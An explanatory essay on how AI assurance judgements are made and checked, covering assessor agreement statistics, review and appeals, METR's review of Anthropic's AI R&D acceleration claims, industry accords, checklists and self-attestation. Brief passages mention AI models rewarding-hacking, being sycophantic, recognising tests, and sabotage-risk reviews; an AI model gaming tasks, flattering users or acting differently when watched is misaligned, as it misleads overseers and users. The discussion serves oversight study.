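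The report also gives OpenAI two different overall grades, C in the table and C+ in the text. OpenAI's score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 for a C+. Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66, just short of the 2.7 for a B-, so the institute seems to round down and the table is probably right. OpenAI would probably have received a C+ if one reviewer had graded it a whole letter higher in one domain. The difference between the two grades therefore does not mean much, and neither does the arrow in the table showing that OpenAI's grade fell.

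### Measuring agreement between assessors

Records explain individual decisions, but checking whether a scheme produces consistent results requires giving the same cases to two assessors and comparing their answers.

Suppose two assessors separately judge the same 50 criteria.

| | Second assessor: met | Second assessor: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: met | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| First assessor: not met | 5 | 8 | 13 |
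| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

They agree on 38 of the 50, or 76%. But they would agree on many criteria even if they paid no attention to the evidence, because both say "met" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *CUAAudit* (2026), which compares AI models as auditors of computer-using agents, gives the standard formula:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first assessor says "met" 74% of the time and the second 70%, so by chance both would say "met" on 0.74 × 0.70 = 51.8% of the criteria. Both would say "not met" on 0.26 × 0.30 = 7.8%. Together that makes 59.6%, and

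κ = (0.76 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.41

Chance alone would produce about 30 agreements, and the assessors reached 8 of the roughly 20 further agreements possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

This figure is imprecise because it is based on only 50 criteria. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.70, or from nearly useless to fairly good.

Kappa also doesn't show why the assessors disagree. Here the 12 disagreements split 7 to 5, so neither assessor is much stricter than the other. If the first assessor had been the lenient one in all 12 cases, raw agreement would still be 76% and kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.44. But the remedy would be different, because the result would depend on which assessor the vendor hired. Scheme operators should therefore check the table as well as kappa.

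Kappa can also be low when nearly everything passes. If two assessors judge 50 criteria, both say "met" on 45 and "not met" on 1, and disagree on the other 4, with each saying "met" on 2 of them, they agree on 92%, but kappa is only 0.29. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether AI models follow their developers' behaviour rules, attributed the seemingly low kappas among its human raters to this effect, since most of the responses complied. The explanation is reasonable, but the low figure is still a warning, because when failures are rare, high raw agreement is weak evidence that assessors can recognise them.

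### How far AI assessors agree

Few studies have measured whether assessors agree about the same AI system or company. Lam and colleagues warned in 2024 that audit quality could be inconsistent without standard procedures, but they had no measurements of how consistent it was.

The most relevant study, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), describes a method intended to make security assessments reproducible. An assessor inspects files such as build logs and uses a rubric to score each security control from 0 to 3. Software then turns the scores into results by fixed rules. Two assessors scored 30 controls. They gave the same score to 60% of them and differed by more than one level on only one.

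Weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the version. The assessors differed where the only evidence was a narrative description. The software will always produce the same result from the same scores, but the two assessors scored differently even with a rubric designed to make their scores match. In ambiguous cases, Huang and colleagues used the lower score. This makes results more consistent, but it sometimes marks a company down for poor paperwork.

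*Beyond Training* (2026) had two raters score seven mechanisms for governing AI systems in use on a four-point scale. They agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53, 0.63 or 0.74, depending on how heavily it penalised one-point differences, so the same ratings could count as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement. The paper reports all three values, but the version that gave 0.74 was chosen before anyone compared the ratings. One more agreement would have raised the 0.74 to 0.87. With so few items, the raw count of five agreements out of seven is more informative than any kappa.

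The Transparency Index achieved higher agreement than either. Its two scorers agreed 89.4% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75 if both awarded points at about the average rate before companies responded (roughly 31%). But checking whether a company has disclosed its energy use is easier than judging whether its human oversight is appropriate. The two scorers also worked from the same information. In a separate exercise, the team and an AI agent each searched for disclosures by six companies. The agent missed information that the team found for an average of 8 indicators per company, and found information that the team had overlooked for an average of 13. Assessors who gather their own evidence would probably agree less often than those who work from the same evidence.

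Other studies measure agreement about AI outputs, which is only part of an assessment. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people judged whether an AI model's answers were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or told them what they wanted to hear. The average kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict but only 0.21 for a score from 1 to 5. Some of that drop is expected, since five levels give assessors more ways to disagree than two. Still, a scheme that moves from "met" and "not met" to a graded scale should check that its assessors can use the extra levels consistently.

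An earlier version of the same study reported a kappa of 0.71 for three of the raters and cited it as confirmation that sycophancy was well defined. The 0.58 figure also excludes one pair of raters, because one of them gave the same label to all 18 answers they shared, which leaves kappa undefined. The raters weren't independent of the author. None of this is unusual in a small study, and the author disclosed it, but it shows how much a single agreement figure can depend on which raters and items are included.

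Pooling different questions can also make agreement look stronger than it is. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports an overall kappa of 0.54 among its human annotators, which is higher than the average for the separate dimensions they judged. A scheme could similarly report good overall agreement while its assessors disagree badly about fairness.

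Automated assessors have the same difficulties. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three AI models judged transcripts of other models for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming a task instead of doing it). Their agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was between 0.63 and 0.75. When the same three judged how realistic the test scenarios were, their agreement was between −0.04 and 0.15, which is close to chance. Realism matters a lot because models can often recognise tests.

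Low agreement may have causes other than bad judges. *CUAAudit* suggests that success may be hard to infer, several interpretations may be plausible, or auditors may rely on different unstated assumptions. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because judges can share a mistake. Two assessors who both accept the vendor's guesses about applicants' sex will agree perfectly about the selection rates, but both could be wrong. AI judges trained on similar data may also share mistakes.

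None of these studies had two separate teams assess the same product from start to finish. Until somebody does this, a buyer can't know how much an assurance conclusion depends on who reached it.

### Calibration, double scoring and precedents

In a calibration exercise, a scheme gives all its assessors the same case file. They score it alone, then compare their answers and discuss the differences. Suppose the file describes recruiters who never see the applicants a hiring tool rejected, and the assessors split evenly on whether this is "appropriate human oversight". The scheme's owner could then add a note that somebody must also look at a sample of rejected applications.

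The assessors should then score a different case, because if they score the first one again, they will agree from memory of the discussion. Calibration also can't show that the agreed reading is right. Assessors who all come from testing firms might agree on a reading that no rejected applicant would accept, so it would help to include some outsiders in the discussion.

Assessors' agreement with themselves is also worth checking. In the drug discovery study, annotators received five questions twice to test this. If an assessor answers the same question differently a month later, better wording may help, but until the assessor's answers are consistent, they can't be expected to match anyone else's.

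In double scoring, two assessors judge the same criteria in a real assessment, as in the Transparency Index. The second assessor must not see the first one's scores, because agreeing with an answer is much easier than reaching it independently. Scoring everything twice nearly doubles the work, so a smaller scheme could double-score a random fifth of its criteria and every result close to a pass mark. The random sample measures agreement in general, and the results near a pass mark are the ones where a second assessor is most likely to change the decision. The scheme should keep both original scores after the assessors reach a consensus, so that the record still shows where they disagreed, which is evidence that a criterion is unclear.

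A precedent file collects past judgement records, sorted by criterion and with the vendors' names removed. Suppose the next hiring tool selects 30% of men and 25.5% of women in a larger test, and the difference is statistically significant. The assessor would find Calder's decision that a 5.5-point gap matters and have to decide whether a 4.5-point gap does too. The assessor could depart from the precedent but would have to explain why. After several such cases, the meaning of "practical" within the scheme would be fairly clear.

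The first decision risks becoming a rule only because it came first. Calder made it over the objection of a colleague, Osei, under time pressure and with one customer's records unchecked. The file should therefore keep Osei's dissent next to the decision. The scheme's owner should also review the precedents regularly and either make them written rules or overturn them.

The Transparency Index has done something like this for companies that train their models on another firm's cloud service and don't have the figures for energy use. After discussing such cases with companies, the team changed its rules for 2025 to give a company the point if it discloses that it lacks the information and names the firm that has it. A company can therefore score a point for energy use without disclosing how much energy it used. The rule is public, so readers who think it is too generous can subtract the point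 from the company's score.

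## Reviewing the judgement, and who may review it

Ruth Calder has decided that the hiring tool doesn't meet its fairness criterion. Her colleague Daniel Osei disagrees, and the vendor will probably lose sales. Someone else needs a chance to check whether Calder is wrong. A scheme can provide several such checks, from a colleague who reads the file before publication to a public body that inspects assessors years later.

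### A second reviewer and a separate decision

Under ISQM 2, an IAASB standard for accountants, a reviewer from outside the engagement team evaluates the team's significant judgements and must finish by the date of the report. Someone who has led the engagement must wait at least two years before reviewing it.

A reviewer of Calder's record would probably start with the customer whose records show a ratio of 0.6, and insist that somebody check the vendor's explanation. A reviewer can also catch a wrong sum or a reason that doesn't support the decision, but not something missing from the file. If the vendor never mentioned an earlier failed test, neither Calder nor the reviewer will know about it. A reviewer from the same firm also shares its interest in keeping the client.

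Publishing the review lets outsiders judge how thorough the reviewer was. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was very little risk of the company's AI models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by colleagues and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's AI model, of the risk assessment. Claude may raise useful questions, but it is hardly an independent reviewer of whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

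A scheme can also give the final decision to someone who did not take part in the assessment. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, requires this for certificates. Calder would then only recommend "not met", and someone who had never met the vendor would decide. This helps when an auditor has spent three weeks in a vendor's office and finds it awkward to fail people she now knows. But the person deciding usually knows only what the auditor wrote.

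### Letting the assessed organisation correct the draft

The vendor knows its product better than Calder does, so showing it the draft makes sense. It might point out that she has named the wrong version, or produce the settings file that proves the other customer changed the cut-off. But it has little reason to point out mistakes in its favour, and it may try to change the wording of a finding as well as the facts.

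Anthropic's control over METR's drafts has varied between agreements. In September 2026, METR (2026) wrote a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions.

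Anthropic announced new terms that month under which it gave up its veto over METR's risk assessments, according to a Ukrainian-language article on the site InternetUA (Сизов, 2026). The company can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

An unused veto can still affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write. A scheme should limit the assessed organisation to correcting factual errors and should keep the draft that the organisation saw. METR (2026) did something close to this for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, publishing both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that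 the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Appeals and complaints

If the vendor disagrees with the result after Calder's firm issues it, the vendor can appeal. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the people who handle an appeal to be different from those who did the audit and those who made the decision. The vendor would probably use Osei's argument about unclear rules, and might win.

Appeals mostly catch errors that hurt the vendor, since no vendor appeals against a pass. Suppose a scheme wrongly fails ten tools and wrongly passes ten. If appeals correct eight of the wrong fails, two wrong fails and ten wrong passes remain. There are fewer errors overall, but most of those left favour vendors.

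A complaints procedure can partly correct this by letting employers and applicants challenge a pass. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to have such a procedure. It works better for employers, who can count their own selections, than for a rejected woman, who may not know that a tool rejected her and can't see how male applicants fared.

### Accrediting the assessor

Accreditation examines the assessor's firm rather than a single result. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements on matters such as what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can check whether a certification body meets both standards.

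Accreditation should catch a firm that sends people with no knowledge of AI or has no working appeals procedure. It should also catch a firm that advises a client on its management system and then certifies it, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids. It is unlikely to catch a poor judgement in one file, because accreditors examine only a sample of a firm's work.

ISO/IEC 42006 also covers only management systems. A firm could be fully competent under it to judge whether the vendor of the hiring tool has a sensible release procedure, yet have nobody who could test the tool. An employer who sees an accreditation mark should ask what the accreditation covers.

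### Oversight of assessors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a body that would oversee the firms auditing AI companies. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the financial auditors of public companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The Board inspects samples of finished audits and can penalise audit firms.

An overseer can compare assessors. If one firm passes 95% of hiring tools and the others pass about 60%, the overseer can reopen some of that firm's files to find out whether it has better clients or lower standards. A reviewer inside the firm could not easily notice the difference in pass rates. But by the time the overseer acts, employers may have relied on the firm's results for a year or more. Oversight also depends on the overseer having enough staff and using them, which has been a problem in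 New York.

### How New York enforced Local Law 144

Besides the bias audit, Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The law lets employers decide whether their tools fall within its scope, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The researchers call this "null compliance".

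Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but employers also had some freedom to decide that a tool with a bad result was out of scope. Checking the published audits more carefully wouldn't reveal whether they had done so.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, though they didn't establish that all 17 broke the law.

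The department also relied heavily on complaints, but had received only two. When the comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. So the small number of complaints was weak evidence of how well employers were complying.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is probably the most detailed public example of an outsider reviewing an AI company's judgement about itself. The judgement concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up the company's own progress.

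In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the policy in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on this assessment or see the redacted material.

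In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a private version that expressed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

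#### What METR saw

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's description of this access as unprecedented. The access included forecasts of how a future model would perform.

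METR still saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Brinsa adds that METR hadn't asked to try those models. METR worked from records and interviews, so it relied on Anthropic for the scores used in its calculations.

#### Where METR disagreed

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

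Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was consistent with that indicator, but a reader wouldn't have guessed how close the figure was to two, or that Anthropic itself was unsure. Only a reviewer who had seen both the private and public versions could have pointed this out.

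In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR made its own estimate of the speed-up. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Its team was not unanimous about the main conclusion.

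The main public evidence was a score combining many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate was 1.4.

Even a reader who accepts METR's figure of 2 can doubt that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR and the policy use different baselines. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR's is the rate over a set period. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling on METR's measure would be only about a 1.67-fold increase on the policy's. Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. The public evidence seems to better support METR's more cautious "plausible", though the redacted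 evidence may be stronger.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks.

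Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because a second expert might have reached a different figure from the same evidence. METR did list what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to rely on METR's account.

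Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that the check was dropped too, but couldn't make Anthropic continue it.

#### Expected or observed

In a stock-market filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

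The policy allows this because an expected speed-up is enough. But the statement doesn't settle whether the July models had already crossed the threshold, which METR thought plausible. It also doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, although it came only five days after METR's publications. Any scheme with an "observed or expected" criterion should require the assessed organisation to record which applies, and from what date.

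Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Congress has less technical expertise than METR, but a company can't refuse a subpoena as easily as it can refuse METR.

### Independence, competence and who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

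*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly questioned the August report. That disagreement is some evidence that METR can be independent in practice, but the dropped check supports Gyges's point about authority, which would hold even if both sides were more courteous.

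In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise in advanced models, including the ways tests can mislead, and not to hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators meet them.

For ordinary products, the vendor usually pays the assessor. There is good evidence from another field that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

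The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Still, a scheme for hiring tools could copy all the changes. Vendors would pay a standard fee into a fund, the scheme would choose the assessor, and a second assessor would rerun a sample of the tests. Calder would then have no reason to worry that the vendor might choose another assessor next year. This works only if vendors can't switch to an easier scheme, so it may need the backing of a law or a large group of buyers.

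An independent assessor also has to be competent, and one person rarely has every skill. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. Assessing the hiring tool requires at least a statistician and someone who understands recruitment. Checking competence and independence separately would help, because some of the people who best understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it, or may want to.

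### What governments have asked for

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on AI models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

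The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It names subjects for the controls, such as cybersecurity and biological risks, but each company sets up its own controls. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended, even if they were designed to do very little.

Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the rules required it. She also praises the joint certification from AICPA and AIUC, and Schellman is an authorised auditor for AIUC-1. These ties are a reason to be careful with her remedy, though they don't make her wrong about the gap. Her remedy includes minimum qualifications and, where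 appropriate, accreditation, but strict entry rules could exclude a group like METR as well as incompetent firms.

The White House published deadlines in December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work a month before there are definite standards to audit against. An auditor could use that month to challenge weak drafts, but one who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so it may not need to hire anyone new.

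Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" advanced AI is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Her argument applies less to security or record-keeping, where auditors already have something to check. By her reasoning, publishing the evidence about loss of control so that many researchers can argue about it may be more useful for now than a private auditor's opinion.

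Unlike the accord, Illinois's SB 315 makes independent compliance audits compulsory from 2028, and it leaves more time to settle how to do them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large developers of advanced AI to have such audits every year. But New York's experience suggests that a legal duty achieves little if nobody checks who has complied.

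The UK government's roadmap focuses on assessors and doesn't require any developer to hire one. It sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who work in AI assurance, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This addresses Desai's complaint more directly than the accord does, though a voluntary code won't stop a vendor from choosing an assessor who ignores it. The roadmap dates from Keir Starmer's government, which is no longer in office.

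### When a conclusion lapses

A correct conclusion can become wrong after the assessor signs it, so schemes usually set an expiry date. Certificates under ISO/IEC 17021-1 last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. Local Law 144 forbids employers from using a tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old, and AIUC-1 requires new tests every quarter.

A fixed expiry period is easy to enforce, but setting one means guessing how fast things will change. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models now improve as much in one year as they used to in two, at least on well-specified tasks. An expiry period that made sense in 2024 may therefore be too long now. A year may be fine for a simple hiring tool that nobody updates.

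A scheme should also list events that reopen an assessment early, whatever the expiry date. For the hiring tool, they might include these:

| Event | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases version 3.0 | Repeat the test, because the conclusion covers only version 2.1 |
| The vendor changes the default cut-off | Work out the selection rates again from the applicants' scores |
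| The other customer turns out to have used the default cut-off | Find out why its ratio was 0.6 when the test gave 0.82 |
| The scheme's owner defines a "practical" gap as 6 points or more | Decide again on the same evidence, since the gap was 5.5 points |
| Someone shows that the vendor guessed applicants' sex from their names | Suspend the conclusion until someone has corrected the counts |

An assessment can also extend to systems that don't exist yet. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its conclusion to apply to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the whole assessment for every small update. But the company may be the one deciding whether a new model is still within the scope, so an outsider should check that decision.

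Assessors can commit to reopening their own work. When METR published its two reviews of the February risk report, it expected Anthropic to update the public version, and it promised a further review if the changes materially affected its opinions.

Somebody has to notice when one of these events happens. The vendor will usually know first, but it has much more reason to report a change that might overturn a "not met" than one that threatens a pass. A scheme can require vendors to report both kinds of change, and can keep a public register showing which conclusions are current, under review or withdrawn. An employer who finds a two-year-old brochure could then look up version 2.1 before buying the tool.

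## How checklists, self-attestation and narrative reports compare

For a full assessment of the hiring tool, the vendor would have to pay an assessor, commit a lot of staff time and repeat some of the work for version 3.0. The vendor could instead fill in a checklist, sign a statement or write a report about its principles. All three take less money and staff time, and sometimes they are all an employer needs.

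### Checklists

A checklist sets the questions in advance, and usually the possible answers too. Checklists vary widely in the evidence they require. InfoGovANZ's *AI and IG Governance Checklist* (2025), from an information-governance network in Australia and New Zealand, is a bare list of boxes to tick, with a blank space for notes after each group. One box is for an impact assessment that "identifies fairness, bias, explainability, and records-management risks".

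One tick therefore covers several risks, and a vendor that had examined its record-keeping closely but fairness only briefly could probably convince itself that it could tick the box. The item has no field for the assessment, its date or the name of whoever read it. The vendor could also tick the box after identifying a serious risk and doing nothing about it.

The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) divides the work between a reporter and a reviewer. The reporter collects evidence from people who know the system. For each question, the reporter writes a short explanation, gives the location of the supporting document, and adds initials and a date. The reviewer then reads the evidence, notes any limitations or harms, and marks the criterion "Yes", "No", "Partial" or "NA".

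The checklist includes an example about a model that predicts when children's asthma will get worse. One question is whether the team will systematically compare patients' outcomes across demographic groups. The reporter writes that emergency admissions are lower overall with the model, and that outcomes are similar for every group except Black patients, who have more emergency admissions after discharge at the same risk threshold. The reviewer notes the poorer outcomes, asks which threshold the team chose and why, and marks the criterion "Partial".

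The same team could have ticked the box on a bare checklist, because it did compare the groups. Anyone who reads this form learns about the worse outcomes for Black patients. But the reviewer doesn't explain the "Partial" rating. It might reflect the missing information about the threshold, which the team could supply in an afternoon, or the outcomes themselves, which might require a different model. An extra column for the reason would help, because the form currently lets a reviewer record a judgement in one word.

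The reviewer also needn't be independent. The Coalition for Health AI prefers an outside review but allows an executive of the same organisation to do it. In the sample version history, the reviewer and one of the two reporters work at the Mayo Clinic.

The Coalition chose the questions largely by survey. It included practices that at least half of the respondents rated "extremely important", or that people judged extremely important after further discussion. This shows that many people in the field value these practices, but it doesn't show that the practices make AI systems safer or fairer.

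#### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

People worried about box-ticking well before these two lists appeared. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed some of the practitioners, drafted a checklist, and revised it after two rounds of workshops.

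They found that work on fairness often depended on individuals who happened to notice a problem and were willing to be unpopular. "I get paid to go fast," one practitioner said. Another wanted people to be able to raise a problem without being called a troublemaker. A checklist could help by making it part of everyone's job to raise problems, so that nobody has to choose to be the difficult colleague. This may be the best reason for a company to have a checklist, though it has little to do with informing outsiders.

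The practitioners also expected some teams to complete the items superficially. One predicted that any item with a numerical target would become "easy to game". Madaio and colleagues therefore left out thresholds and used verbs such as "scrutinize", which they hoped would prompt discussion.

That choice suits a team designing a product better than an employer buying one. The hiring vendor's engineers could spend an afternoon scrutinising fairness, complete the item honestly, and still sell a tool that selects very few women. The study recorded what practitioners wanted from a checklist but didn't test whether products became fairer. In a follow-up paper, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues observe that general-purpose checklists can lack the relevance or detail people need to use them.

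Surgery has better data on the results of using checklists. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (2009) reports that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist. Hospitals across Ontario later adopted checklists under a policy that made them publish how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant fall in deaths (0.71% to 0.65%) or complications, although nearly all the large community hospitals later reported at least 99% compliance.

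Neither study was a randomised trial, and the Ontario results don't rule out a modest benefit. But they suggest that a regulator who required AI checklists and counted the completed forms could record very high compliance while learning very little from it.

A checklist takes little effort to complete, especially if one person can fill it in without collecting documents. It works best for things that people agree on but easily forget, such as whether anyone tested the version now on sale. It works badly for a question like "Is this gap acceptable?", because a tick records the answer but not the disagreement about it.

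### Self-attestation

In a self-attestation, an organisation decides for itself whether it meets a set of requirements, often written by someone else, and then signs a statement that it does. Unlike an anonymous tick on a checklist, the signature identifies who is responsible if the statement is false. How much this is worth depends on whether anyone will check the statement and what happens to the signatory if they find a problem.

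#### Internal control under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains one of the most demanding forms of self-attestation. The Act classes tools that filter job applications as high-risk, and their providers assess them through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets them. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods.

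Internal control involves no outside body. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. The authorities can fine a provider that has broken the rules. The possibility of inspection and fines gives the provider a reason to be careful that a voluntary statement doesn't.

The Act requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, but it sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. If the hiring vendor sold its tool in the EU, it would have to decide for itself whether a ratio of 0.82 was good enough. An employer would see the CE mark and the vendor's instructions for use, but would have no general right to read the file containing the vendor's reasons. Internal control therefore produces a record of the judgement if the vendor does the work properly, but that record is mainly for regulators.

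These duties were originally due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. Vendors can check the current text of the Act for the date that applies.

#### Government self-assessments

Some governments assess their own AI projects in a similar way. Under the Australian Capital Territory Government's *ACT AI Assurance Framework*, staff assess their project's risks against a set of ethical principles. For each principle, the form then shows the highest risk and the number of risks ranked medium or higher.

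This is a sensible way to combine results, because a serious fairness risk stays visible however well the project does on everything else. But the staff supply the ratings, so the form will understate a risk if they underestimate it in good faith or rate it low to avoid an argument.

The form then goes to an AI Advisory Group, which can challenge it, before an authorised official may approve the project. This makes the process stronger than pure self-attestation. The ACT Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* also warns staff that the public may be able to obtain their answers under freedom-of-information law. That could lead staff to answer more carefully or merely more vaguely.

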